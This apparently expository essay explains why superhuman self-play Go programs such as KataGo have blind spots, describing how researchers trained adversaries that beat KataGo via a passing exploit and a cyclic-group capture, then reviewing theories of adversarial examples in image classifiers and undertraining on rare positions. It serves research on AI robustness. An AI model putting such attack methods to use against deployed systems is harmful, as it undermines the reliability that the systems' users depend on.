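# Why superhuman game-playing networks have exploitable blind spots: adversarial examples or undertraining on rare positions

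## How self-play Go programs learn and how they were beaten

In self-play training, a game program learns by playing against copies of itself. Since 2017 this method has produced programs for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) that no human can match in ordinary play. But some of the Go programs have blind spots. In certain kinds of position, they misjudge who is winning so badly that a far weaker opponent that can create such a position beats them nearly every time.

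Most of what researchers know about these blind spots comes from KataGo, a free Go program that David Wu published in 2019. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program only to beat KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at settings well above human strength, but a novice can beat this second program. In this line of work, the fixed program under attack is called the victim, and the program trained only to beat it is called the adversary.

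### The rules of Go

*The game of Go* (Tromp, 2014) reduces the game to ten short rules, and AlphaZero and KataGo use versions of them. Two players, Black and White, take turns placing a stone on an empty point of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the grid lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties. A lone stone in the middle of the board has four, and a large group may have a dozen. An empty point that touches two stones of the same group counts as one liberty. When a player fills a group's last liberty, the whole group comes off the board.

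A group is permanently safe if it has two eyes, which are empty points that the group completely encloses. If a group has one eye and no other liberty, the opponent can capture it by playing inside the eye, because that stone takes the group's last liberty. If the group has two eyes, a stone played in either one has no liberty of its own and leaves the group the other eye as a liberty, so the stone captures nothing and is itself removed. Players call a group alive if it can secure two eyes, and dead if it can neither make two eyes nor escape, even while its stones are still on the board.

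Two neighbouring groups of opposite colours often both lack two eyes, and each can survive only by capturing the other. This is called a capturing race. In the simplest cases, counting liberties is enough to tell who wins. If each group has four liberties, the player who moves first wins. If one has five and the other has four, the group with five is safe even if the opponent moves first. A player who miscounts will ignore a group that needs help.

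Another rule prevents endless repetition. Sometimes a player captures a single stone with a stone that the opponent could capture immediately, and the two could keep recapturing forever. Players call this a ko. The opponent must play elsewhere before recapturing, usually making a threat too large to ignore. Tromp's rules cover this with a broader ban called superko, which forbids any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board.

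The game ends when both players pass in succession. Each player then scores one point for every stone of their own on the board and one for every empty point from which only their colour is reachable. White also receives a few extra points, called komi, for moving second. The first successful attack on KataGo depended on how the board is scored.

### The AlphaZero training loop

KataGo learns by a procedure that DeepMind developed for its program AlphaZero. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a single neural network with two outputs. Given a position, the policy head returns a probability *p* for each possible next move, and the value head returns a number *v* that estimates the final result. The network's parameters are random at the start of training, so its first outputs are random too.

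The program does not simply play the move that the policy head rates highest. It first runs a tree search. Each step of the search starts from the present position, walks down through moves it has already tried, and adds one new position at the end of the walk, which the network then evaluates. In the version that Wang and colleagues set out, the search chooses at each point of the walk the move *c* with the highest value of

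V(c) + α · p(c) · √(S − 1) / (1 + S(c))

Here V(c) is the average of the network's evaluations over all positions examined so far beyond *c*, S(c) is the number of those positions, S is the same count for the position where the move is being chosen, and α is a constant. The left-hand term favours moves that have turned out well. The right-hand term favours moves to which the policy head gives a high probability and which the search has seldom tried. On the opponent's turns, the second term is subtracted and the search picks the move with the lowest result. A program's number of visits is the number of positions it examines before it moves, and more visits mean stronger play. AlphaZero used 800 visits per move in training.

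When the search stops, the moves it visited most are usually better than the ones the policy head would have picked unaided. The program plays one of them, then searches again for the other side, until the game ends with a result *z*: +1 for a win, −1 for a loss. Now the network can learn. Gradient descent, a procedure that adjusts the parameters in small steps, reduces the quantity

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

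where π(a) is the share of the search's visits that went to move *a*. The first term pulls the value head towards the actual result of the game. The second pulls the policy head towards the search's choices, so that the network gradually learns to guess at once what the search had to work out. The last term, in which θ stands for the parameters and *c* is now just a constant, keeps the parameters small. A better network then makes for a better search, which supplies better targets for the next round. AlphaZero went round this loop for 21 million games of Go in 34 hours, on thousands of specialised chips. The recipe is general, though its products are not: as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out, a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

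The network learns only from positions reached in its own games. Some randomness in the choice of moves widens the range of these positions, but positions that neither copy plays into never contribute to the loss. Silver and colleagues remark that averaging over many positions during the search tends to cancel the network's errors. This holds when some errors are too high and others too low. If the value head makes the same mistake about every position in a branch, the average contains the mistake too, and the search must look far enough ahead to reach the refutation itself.

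In theory, self-play should give some protection against exploitation. Wang and colleagues note that idealised versions of it provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, which in a game like Go is a way of playing that no opponent can exploit. Real training runs stop long before they reach that equilibrium.

Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, cut the computation needed for self-play training by a factor of about fifty. His program, KataGo, overtook ELF OpenGo, an earlier replication of AlphaZero, after 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors (GPUs). KataGo's network has extra outputs, used only in training, that predict details such as who will own each point at the end of the game. It also receives some hand-made inputs, such as liberty counts, because Go networks were known to get these wrong. A crowdsourced effort continued the training, and the network that Wang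 and colleagues attacked had trained on about 57 million self-play games. Wang and colleagues estimate that this network plays like a weak professional without search and passes the best humans at around 128 visits.

### Training a program to beat KataGo

The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any player. The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position and read its outputs, but they could not see its parameters. KataGo did not change during the attack, just as a published program stays fixed once people have downloaded it.

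Wang and colleagues trained an adversary using KataGo's training process, but had it play against a frozen copy of KataGo rather than against itself. They call this victim-play. The adversary's network learned only from its own turns, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it.

The adversary's search also had to change. In self-play, a program can use its own policy head to predict its opponent's replies, because the opponent is itself. Against KataGo, the same method would keep finding defences that KataGo never plays. So wherever KataGo was to move in the search tree, the adversary's search drew a move from KataGo's policy head instead. This let it find lines of play that work against KataGo in particular, including lines that any competent human would refute. These predictions are imperfect, because KataGo plays better with search than with its policy head alone. Wang and colleagues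 also built a version that runs a full KataGo search at each of these points, but this multiplies the adversary's computation by the victim's number of visits.

The adversary began as a small network with random parameters, which would lose every game to a strong opponent and have few successes to learn from. It therefore trained against successively later versions of KataGo, using snapshots that the project publishes from throughout its network's training. In the longer of the two main training runs, the adversary first played a very early snapshot that did not use search. Each time it won more than half its games, it moved on to a later snapshot. After it reached the strongest network, the number of search visits KataGo could use rose in stages to 131,072.

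A program might beat KataGo simply by being better at Go, and Wang and colleagues did not want to count that as an attack. So they tracked how much computation the adversary used and looked for evidence that it would lose to players KataGo beats.

### The pass exploit

The first successful adversary takes one corner, leaves the rest of the board to KataGo, places a few stones in KataGo's area, and passes. KataGo, apparently far ahead, passes too, which ends the game. Two human players would agree that the stray stones are dead and that KataGo has won, but the game is scored automatically. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) explains that KataGo's version of the rules removes only stones that are dead beyond any doubt. The stray stones stay on the board because they could still live if KataGo never answered them. The huge empty region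 around them therefore borders both colours and counts for neither player, while the adversary's corner counts in full, so the adversary wins.

This adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. Even a little search by KataGo prevents most of these wins.

Nobody could win this way against a person, as some Go players objected, but KataGo's network was still wrong under the rules it was given. It receives the scoring rules as part of its input, the rules in these games were among the most common in its training, and Wang and colleagues had turned off the optional settings that make it follow human etiquette about passing. In a sample of 250 games, the value head put KataGo's chance of winning above 99.5% after its last move, but its actual win rate was 1.2%. On average, the network predicted a win by about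 135 points one move before losing by 86.

The adversary's value head, in a much smaller network, predicted the results of the same games almost perfectly, so a neural network can judge these positions. Wang and colleagues conjecture that KataGo misjudges them because they are very unlike anything in its self-play games.

The patch, a few lines of code, lets KataGo pass only when it has no legal move left outside territory enclosed by its own pass-alive groups. *KataGo's Supported Go Rules* (2021) defines a group as pass-alive if the opponent could not capture it even with unlimited consecutive moves. After the patch, the passing adversary lost every game, and KataGo's strength hardly changed. The patched version won 456 of 1,000 games against the unpatched one, played without search.

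The patch also creates a weakness. In some standoffs, whichever side moves first loses its stones, so the program should pass, which the patch forbids. One adversary won by exploiting this but could not beat the unpatched KataGo. Any later attack on the patched program therefore also had to be tested against the original.

### The cyclic attack

Training a new adversary against the patched KataGo took far longer and produced a different attack. For a time, the adversary won by leading KataGo to build a big group with few liberties, amid many kos and single stones under threat of capture. The group sometimes formed a loop, but more often it did not. This attack worked against KataGo without search but almost never at 4,096 visits. Later in training, the adversary settled on leading KataGo to build a cyclic group, which is a connected group that forms a large loop around other stones, and then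 capturing it.

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the paper's authors, annotated one such game on the *Game analysis* page of the project's website. KataGo plays Black, with the patch and 1,600 visits. The adversary opens with poor moves, and by move 9 KataGo estimates its own chance of winning at over 90%, an estimate a human expert would not dispute. At move 20 the adversary starts to build a small group in one quarter of the board, in a shape that players consider dead. Elsewhere the adversary keeps to the second and third lines from the edge, and KataGo takes the centre.

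The dead stones serve as bait, and from move 74 the adversary uses them to begin an encirclement. Over more than a hundred moves, it surrounds the black stones in the top left, which have meanwhile connected into a ring with white stones inside and outside it. KataGo could still save the ring with one simple move, of a kind that Pelrine thinks someone who had played for a few months might find, but it plays elsewhere. The adversary closes the last way out with move 189, and the game is lost for KataGo. Play continues for another 109 moves and ends with White 83.5 points ahead.

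In these games, KataGo's value head usually puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate collapses very late, often one move before the capture. In another game on the same page, at 4,096 visits, the estimate was 91% on move 248, below 1% on move 250, above 99% on move 254, below 1% on move 266, 99% on move 268 and below 1% on move 272. The ring was captured on move 273. A ko fight was going on, and the search seems to have found the danger on some turns and missed it on others.

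Wang and colleagues report that the finished adversary, at 600 visits per move, won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits. It won 95.7% against the patched version, so the attack does not depend on a defect in the patch. It still won most of its games even when KataGo used far more visits, and it won a few games against other Go programs.

Training the adversary took the equivalent of about 2,223 days on a single V100, a data-centre GPU. This is roughly 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, which took at least 15,881 days. An earlier snapshot, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's compute, already won 94% of its games against the patched program. The ratio of games played is much smaller, about one million to 57 million, because each game against a deeply searching victim takes a lot of compute to produce.

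Large rings are rare in normal play. In a comment on the essay *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu guessed that dangerous rings, meaning large ones that are not already safe for some other reason, arise naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand. The adversary creates them at will, and people can too. Pelrine learned the method by studying the adversary's games, then beat KataGo at 100,000 visits without computer help. Because a person can learn and use the method, it is a strategy rather than a memorised sequence of moves that happens to beat one network.

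### A weak player that beats a strong one

The adversaries are still weak at Go. Tony Wang, the paper's first author and a novice, beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 points with Black and by 65.5 with White, and easily beat the passing one. The cyclic adversary also played more than 2,300 games against the public on KGS, an online Go server, and settled at about 17 kyu, a beginner's grade. In these games its search modelled its human opponents as KataGo, which must have made it play worse, but Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model would have helped much, since the adversary does poorly even against versions of KataGo on which it did not train.

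The adversary makes mistakes even in the ring positions it specializes in. Pelrine looked at ten games that it lost to KataGo, and in every one it had induced a ring or a near-ring. In four of them, it could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn with correct play, but it let the ring escape.

The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary. Game theorists call a circular relation like this, as in rock-paper-scissors, non-transitive. Wang and colleagues contrast it with an argument by Czarnecki and colleagues (2020) that real games such as Go become more transitive as the players improve, so the better of two very strong players should win. The circle also makes it harder to call KataGo "superhuman", because estimates of its rating come from chains of matches between programs and people and assume that strength carries over from one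 link to the next. Wu told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not in the worst cases.

### Three explanations

Three hypotheses might explain why a network that judges ordinary positions better than almost any human misjudges these so badly. The first is that they are adversarial examples, like photographs that an image classifier mislabels after a change too slight to alter the right answer. The second is undertraining, meaning that self-play produces so few positions of this kind that the network never became accurate on them. The third is that the network learned a misgeneralised rule, which is right on nearly every training position but systematically wrong on a definable class of others, such as boards with a large ring.

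## What an adversarial example is in image classification

The comparison with adversarial examples comes from research on image classifiers, networks that label a picture as, for example, "cat" or "truck". Nearly every trained classifier will mislabel a picture, often with high confidence, after a well-chosen change that a person cannot see. Researchers have proposed several causes. Some amount to a shortage of training data, so what the comparison means for KataGo depends on the cause.

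### The definition

To a classifier, an image is a list of *d* numbers that give the brightness of its pixels. Write *x* for the image, f(x) for the label that the network returns, and δ for a change to the image. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, give the usual definition. The changed image x + δ is an adversarial example if

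‖δ‖ ≤ ε and f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)

while the true label of x + δ is still that of *x*. The double bars denote a norm, which measures the size of the change. All the changes of size ε or less form a small ball around the image. Many studies use the max norm, under which every pixel may change but none by more than ε. In the standard test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, ε is 8/255, or about 3% of the range from darkest to brightest.

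Researchers can't check the true label of every altered picture, so they limit the size of the change to an ε small enough that a person would still see the same object. This shortcut works less well in Go, where one added stone can change who is winning.

A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of test images that it labels correctly and that no allowed change makes it mislabel. Researchers estimate it by attacking the network, so a weak attack may make the estimate too high.

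### Many small changes that add up

The simplest classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds the products to get a score, and chooses a label based on whether the score is positive or negative. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels with values between 0 and 1, every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and an attacker changes each pixel by 0.01. If each change has the same sign as its pixel's weight, each pixel adds 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 to the score, for a total of 1.0. If the signs are random, most of the contributions cancel, and the score typically changes by about √10,000 × 0.0001 = 0.01, a hundredth as much.

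If the pixels of ordinary images varied independently, each with a standard deviation of 0.3, the score would also have a standard deviation of only 0.3, so a shift of 1.0 would be enough to reverse almost any decision. In general, if the weights have average size *m*, a chosen change moves the score by εmd and a random one by about εm√d. The attacker's advantage is therefore a factor of √d, which grows with the number of pixels.

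Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that this arithmetic is the main cause of adversarial examples in deep networks too. Earlier researchers had attributed them to the networks' extreme non-linearity. Goodfellow and colleagues replied that designers build networks from parts that behave almost linearly because such networks are easier to train.

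If they were right, a very crude attack should work. Their attack computes the gradient of the network's loss with respect to the image, which shows for each pixel whether brightening it would make the network's error larger or smaller. It then moves every pixel by ε in the harmful direction, in a single step:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ J)

where J is the loss. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.25, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Random noise of the same size was a poor substitute. Networks that had trained on noisy digits still misclassified 86% to 90% of the images altered by the attack.

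Many networks are made up of linear pieces, and the strict form of the theory assumes that an image and its adversarial version lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they lie on different pieces, and that moving in the direction of the attack crosses more boundaries between pieces than moving in a random direction. But a network that is not exactly linear might still make errors at about the distance from the original image that a linear model predicts.

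Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, measured that distance. They began with a more ordinary failing, which is that classifiers make mistakes on pictures with random noise. For a linear classifier, the error rate in noise determines how far away the nearest error is:

distance = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel value, μ is the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. If σ = 0.1 and the classifier gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong, the nearest error is 0.23 away from the original picture. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, so a typical noisy copy is 0.1 × √3,072 ≈ 5.5 away, more than 20 times as far as the nearest error.

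Real networks came close to this prediction for most test images, both on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. On this account, adversarial examples are the nearest part of a region of ordinary mistakes, a part that random sampling rarely hits. A theorem about Gaussian noise shows that at least half of noisy images lie within the formula's distance of the error region, whatever its shape. The only remedy for noisy images is therefore to bring the error rate in noise close to zero.

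It is difficult to train a network to classify new noisy pictures accurately. When Ford and colleagues trained a network on noisy CIFAR-10 pictures, it reached 99.9% accuracy on the training pictures but only 77.5% on new pictures with the same noise.

### Patterns that predict the label but break easily

A picture that fools one network often fools another trained separately. Goodfellow and colleagues held that their linear account explains this too. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed instead that both networks have learned the same real but fragile patterns. They define a feature as any function g that computes a number from an image x, such as how furry the picture looks. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · g(x) is above zero. It is robust if that average stays above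 zero after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each image. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, whether or not it is robust.

To test this, they took each CIFAR-10 training picture, picked a class at random, and altered the picture slightly until a standard network assigned it to that class. They then labelled the picture as that class, so the collection looked mislabelled to a person. A new network trained only on these pictures labelled 63.3% of unaltered test pictures correctly, compared with 95.3% for normal training and 10% for guessing. In a harder version, they used a fixed rule to turn each true class into a particular false one, so the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The new network still reached 43.7%. The slight alterations must therefore have contained patterns that help predict the class of ordinary pictures.

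This experiment has held up, but the theory does not explain every case, and Ilyas and colleagues allowed for other causes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) proposed a stricter test of usefulness, under which a feature must also help networks that learn by a different method. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues ran the most direct recent test in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026). They attacked one network and then showed the altered pictures to four others with the same design and training data but different random starting parameters. If the alteration also shifts the other networks' answers, it probably uses a pattern in the data. If it doesn't, the fault is specific to the attacked network, and Crawford and colleagues call it a bug.

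They found both kinds. Very weak attacks often exploited bugs, while stronger ones mostly used patterns in the data. The two kinds also differ in how fragile they are. When Crawford and colleagues applied the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour shifts used in training, the network returned to the correct label for about 86% of the pictures they had built not to transfer, but for under 5% of those from a standard attack.

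Crawford and colleagues also repeated a second experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, who had tried to build a training set containing only robust features. A network trained in the ordinary way on such a set had a robust accuracy of 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for a network trained on attacked pictures. They conclude that the set still contained fragile features.

### Features that share space

A newer theory attributes adversarial examples to how a network stores its features. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of a layer's activations, the numbers it passes to the next layer. A layer with 500 activations has room for only 500 directions at right angles to one another, but it can hold many more features if their directions overlap a little. Researchers call this superposition. It works because few features are active in any one picture, so the overlaps rarely matter. But an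 attacker can slightly activate many features that overlap with a target feature. Each one changes the target's activation a little, and these changes add up as the pixel changes do in the linear example.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in small artificial networks that represent 100 features in 20 dimensions. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and training them to resist attacks reduced their superposition. In a real image classifier, they could test only the second effect, and they had to measure superposition indirectly.

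Stevinson and colleagues controlled the number of dimensions. In an artificial task with as many dimensions as classes, the features did not have to overlap, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. With fewer dimensions, attacks worked, and their directions almost exactly matched those predicted from the overlaps. Attacks transferred between networks in 98% of cases when the training data forced the networks to arrange their features alike, and in 5% when it did not.

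In image classifiers, the predicted side effects of an attack matched the actual ones more closely when the network had fewer dimensions in which to represent the classes. The correlation was 0.89 when the network represented ten CIFAR-10 classes in two dimensions, but 0.16 when it had ten dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples but is not the only cause.

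The theory may also be compatible with fragile features. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) argues that training a network against attacks makes it drop its fragile features, so it has fewer features to store and they overlap less. The paper still describes the origin of adversarial examples as an open question.

### Too little data or too small a network

A network might also be vulnerable because robustness takes more examples to learn than accuracy. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* for a simple case, where two classes form round clouds of points in *d* dimensions, centred on opposite sides of the origin. They set the spread of the clouds so that one labelled example is enough to learn a classifier with an error rate of at most 1%. To keep the error that low against an attacker who can change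 each coordinate by up to ε, a learner needs ε²√d examples, up to constants and a logarithmic factor. No learning method can avoid this requirement, which grows without limit as *d* increases for a fixed ε.

CIFAR-10 showed the same pattern. A network trained on attacked pictures learned to classify the training set almost perfectly even under attack, but its accuracy on new pictures was only 47% under attack, compared with about 87% without one. The network could evidently represent robust answers for the pictures it had seen, but what it had learned did not carry over to others. Schmidt and colleagues also trained networks on subsets of various sizes. On a set of more than 600,000 house-number photographs, ordinary accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did as the subsets grew.

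A suitable network design can make up for some of the missing data. If every input value is either +1 or −1, a network that first rounds its inputs to the nearer of the two erases any change smaller than 1, and a single example is again enough. A similar rounding step greatly reduced the number of examples needed on MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

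Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, looked at the size of the network instead. Suppose that a network with *p* parameters fits *n* noisy examples of dimension *d* more closely than the noise should allow. They proved that, under certain conditions on the data, the steepest slope of its output must then be at least roughly

√(nd / p)

A steep slope means that a small change in the input can produce a large change in the output. A network with about as many parameters as training examples can fit them, but its slope is at least about √*d*, where *d* is the number of pixels. For a picture with 10,000 pixels, that is 100. A small slope requires about *nd* parameters, where *n* is the number of examples. Bubeck and Sellke estimated, with what they called leaps of faith, that a robust ImageNet classifier would need 10 to 100 billion parameters. The robustly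 trained classifiers of the time had 0.1 to 1 billion.

The result depends on its assumptions about the data. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) shows that for more general data, a number of parameters proportional to *n* may be enough. But later work has extended the law to the loss functions that classifiers commonly use, according to *Does Order Matter* (2026).

In Bubeck and Sellke's formula, adding training examples without enlarging the network makes the slope steeper, so the cause they propose is not a shortage of data.

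### On and off the data manifold

More data may prevent some adversarial examples but not others. Real pictures make up a tiny part of all possible arrangements of pixels, and researchers often think of that part as a curved surface called the data manifold. Moving along the surface turns one plausible picture into another, for instance by tilting a letter, while moving off it produces an image that no camera or pen would make.

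Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, built a data set for which they knew exactly the surface the pictures lie on. It contained the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, randomly shifted, stretched, scaled and rotated. Standard attacks moved pictures off the surface almost at a right angle, and for nearly all the altered pictures, the closest point on the surface was the original picture. They then wrote an attack that stayed on the surface by changing only the shift, stretch, scale and rotation. This attack also found pictures that were misclassified, and they looked like normal letters.

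When Stutz and colleagues increased the number of ordinary training pictures from 250 to 40,000, the success rate of the attack that stayed on the surface fell along with the test error. The errors it found were mistakes on unfamiliar but normal letters. The success rate of the standard attack barely changed. It fell with more data only when the training set included attacked pictures, and the network then needed 1.5 to 2 times as much data to be as accurate on unattacked pictures as a normally trained network.

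### Where adversarial training stands

Training on attacked pictures, or adversarial training, remains the main defence. At each step, an attack searches for the change δ that most increases the network's loss on a training picture, and the network then learns from the altered picture with its correct label. In symbols, the training minimises the average of

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(x + δ, y)

where *y* is the correct label. In the first experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues, this cut the error rate under their one-step attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Later versions use attacks of many steps, and researchers usually evaluate the result with AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks.

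*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiles results for 186 adversarially trained classifiers published up to 2024. The most robust one on CIFAR-10 correctly labels 93.6% of unaltered images and 75.28% under attack with ε = 8/255. In 2018, the best published accuracy under attack was 47%, cited by Schmidt and colleagues, who measured it with a different attack. The 30 ImageNet classifiers in the collection average 73.1% accuracy on unaltered images and 46.7% under attack with ε = 4/255.

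Robust networks are also less accurate on unaltered pictures. On average, they score 7.6 percentage points lower on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 lower on ImageNet than normally trained networks of the same or a similar design. Newer methods have not removed this gap. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports that an addition to adversarial training improves robustness, again with a modest loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures.

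Much of the progress has come from scale. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes earlier work on CIFAR-10 in which robust accuracy rose with the size of the network and the training set, which included many synthetic pictures. Robust accuracy levels off near 90%, partly because some of the altered pictures also fool people. The ε is too large for those pictures, so they no longer meet the definition of an adversarial example.

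Adversarial training mainly protects a network against the kind of change it was trained on. Ford and colleagues found that it helped against random noise and blur but lowered accuracy on some other changes, including severely altered contrast, where accuracy fell from about 85% to 55%.

### A symptom with several causes

The definition of an adversarial example therefore leaves the cause of the error open. Schmidt and colleagues propose a shortage of data. The errors that Stutz and colleagues found on the manifold also decrease as ordinary data increases. The noise errors in the work of Ford and colleagues persist on new pictures after the network has learned the training pictures almost perfectly, which again suggests too few examples. Even Goodfellow and colleagues, who blamed linearity, compared classifiers to a Potemkin village, a facade that holds up on naturally occurring data but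 fails on inputs that are improbable under the data distribution. This is close to the undertraining explanation for KataGo's blind spots.

So a network's failures may be adversarial examples and still result from undertraining. Fixing the failures by retraining does not rule out adversarial examples either, because the standard defence against them is to retrain on more data. The kind of data that helps is more informative. Against the standard attack on letters, adding attacked examples helped, but adding ordinary ones did almost nothing. In Go, however, undertraining on rare positions could produce the same result if ordinary self-play games hardly ever contain the positions that the network needs.

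### How to recognise the image-style failure

The form of the failure might distinguish between the explanations if its cause cannot. Adversarial examples for image classifiers have four typical features, and a failure in a game network can have only some of them.

An adversarial change to an image can be tiny. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the label that a large ImageNet classifier gave a photograph by altering each pixel by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record.

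Nearly every normal picture also has an adversarial example close to it, so an attacker can start from almost any of them. A simple classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on the original images and 99% on the same images after the attack. A network that is reliable around all its usual inputs and fails only on one unusual kind of input does not fit this description.

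The changes in an adversarial example look meaningless to people. Standard attacks produce what looks like random noise, whereas the errors that Stutz and colleagues found on the manifold involve visible changes such as a tilted letter. How meaningless the changes look is a matter of degree. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed which label a machine had given to each adversarial image and did better than chance on most of them.

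Adversarial examples take little computation to find. The one-step attack needs a single gradient calculation per picture, which takes about as much computation as one training step on that picture. Training the cyclic adversary took vastly more, but the comparison is not quite fair, because an attacker needs the network's parameters to compute a gradient, and the adversary had no access to KataGo's.

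## What undertraining on rare positions means

According to the undertraining explanation, KataGo mishandles large rings because they hardly ever arise in its training games. If this is right, training on more of them would fix the problem.

### Coverage

Suppose that a program plays a very large number of games against itself, and let d(s) be the share of all the positions in those games that are the position *s*. The coverage of a class of positions *C* is the total weight of its members:

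coverage(C) = Σ d(s), summed over every *s* in *C*

Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, use the same idea to study what can be learned from a fixed collection of games. They take the ratio of how often a situation arises under the strategies that matter to how often it arises in the data. For the learning method they analyse, the number of games needed grows in proportion to that ratio, and if the situation never arises in the data, no number of games is enough. The ratio is high for KataGo and large rings, because a ring appears in almost every game against the cyclic adversary but, by Wu's estimate, in fewer than one self-play game in a thousand.

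Coverage has to refer to a class of positions because single positions rarely repeat once a game is under way. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained networks to evaluate chess positions from 10 million human games. Only 1.33% of their 10,000 test puzzles began from a position in the training data, yet the largest network solved 95.4% of the puzzles without search. A network can judge a position it has never seen if it has learned from enough similar ones. But it is hard to decide which positions count as similar. A large ring of stones in Go, for example, looks locally like any other large group and differs only in that its ends meet.

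A network is undertrained on a class of positions when it gets them wrong because its training games contained too few of them, or none. If Wang and colleagues are right about the boards left by the passing adversary, KataGo's training games included almost none of them. But a network can also be wrong about a class after training on many examples, and then more games of the same kind will not help. For example, the chess networks of Ruoss and colleagues receive only the current board, not the moves that led to it. A game is drawn if the same position occurs three times, but these networks cannot distinguish a first occurrence from a third, however many examples they train on.

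Large rings seem to be rare rather than absent. Wu estimated the frequency of dangerous rings from experience, not by counting them in KataGo's training games, and noted that a notable case comes up in top professional play only every few years. The network that Wang and colleagues attacked was trained on 57 million games, and 0.1% of those would be 57,000. That is far more than a person would need to learn from, but it is an upper limit. The games would also differ in the size of the ring, the number of liberties each group has, whether the ring contains an eye and whether the stones inside it can live, so there would be many fewer examples of any one combination.

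### Why training tolerates rare errors

If one game in a thousand contains a dangerous ring, and the ring is on the board for a tenth of the game, then one position in 10,000 has such a ring. Suppose the value head predicts a certain win for the ring's owner in these positions (*v* = +1), but the owner loses (*z* = −1). The squared error (*z* − *v*)² is then 4, the largest possible, but averaged over all positions, these errors add only 4 / 10,000 = 0.0004 to the loss.

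For comparison, Trudeau and Bowling (2023) trained AlphaZero programs on 9-by-9 Go and measured an average value loss of 0.293 on the programs' own games (*Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*). Removing an error of 0.0004 would lower that loss by about 0.14%.

Gradient descent will still make a correction with a gain that small if it doesn't increase the loss elsewhere. But the network uses the same parameters to evaluate rings and other groups. If correcting the error shifted accurate predictions for ordinary positions by 0.02, which is one percentage point of winning probability, it would add 0.02² = 0.0004 to the loss and cancel the whole benefit. With enough training, a large network might learn a correction without this side effect. The arithmetic is therefore a reason to expect slow learning, but not proof that the error would last forever.

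Programs can partly compensate by training more often on selected positions. The program in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) draws 70% of its training positions according to how much the search and the policy head differed on the best move, and the other 30% uniformly to preserve coverage. KataGo uses a similar weighting. Such weighting speeds up learning where the search finds a move the policy head missed. It doesn't help with moves that both miss, and it can only choose among positions the games have already reached.

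### Rarity and error in Connect Four

To test whether networks are worse on rarer positions, researchers need a game in which they can look up the right answers. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) used Connect Four, in which two players drop discs into seven columns and try to line up four. A conventional program can work out who wins from any position with perfect play.

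They first counted how often each position came up while AlphaZero programs of many sizes were training, and ranked the positions from most to least common. The frequency of the position at rank *n* was roughly

S(n) ∝ 1 / n^α

with an exponent α between about 0.8 and 1.0. This pattern is called Zipf's law and is best known from the frequencies of words. If α is 1, the position at rank 10,000 occurs one ten-thousandth as often as the commonest position. Among 100 million different positions, the top 10,000 would then account for about half of all visits, and the other 99.99 million would share the rest.

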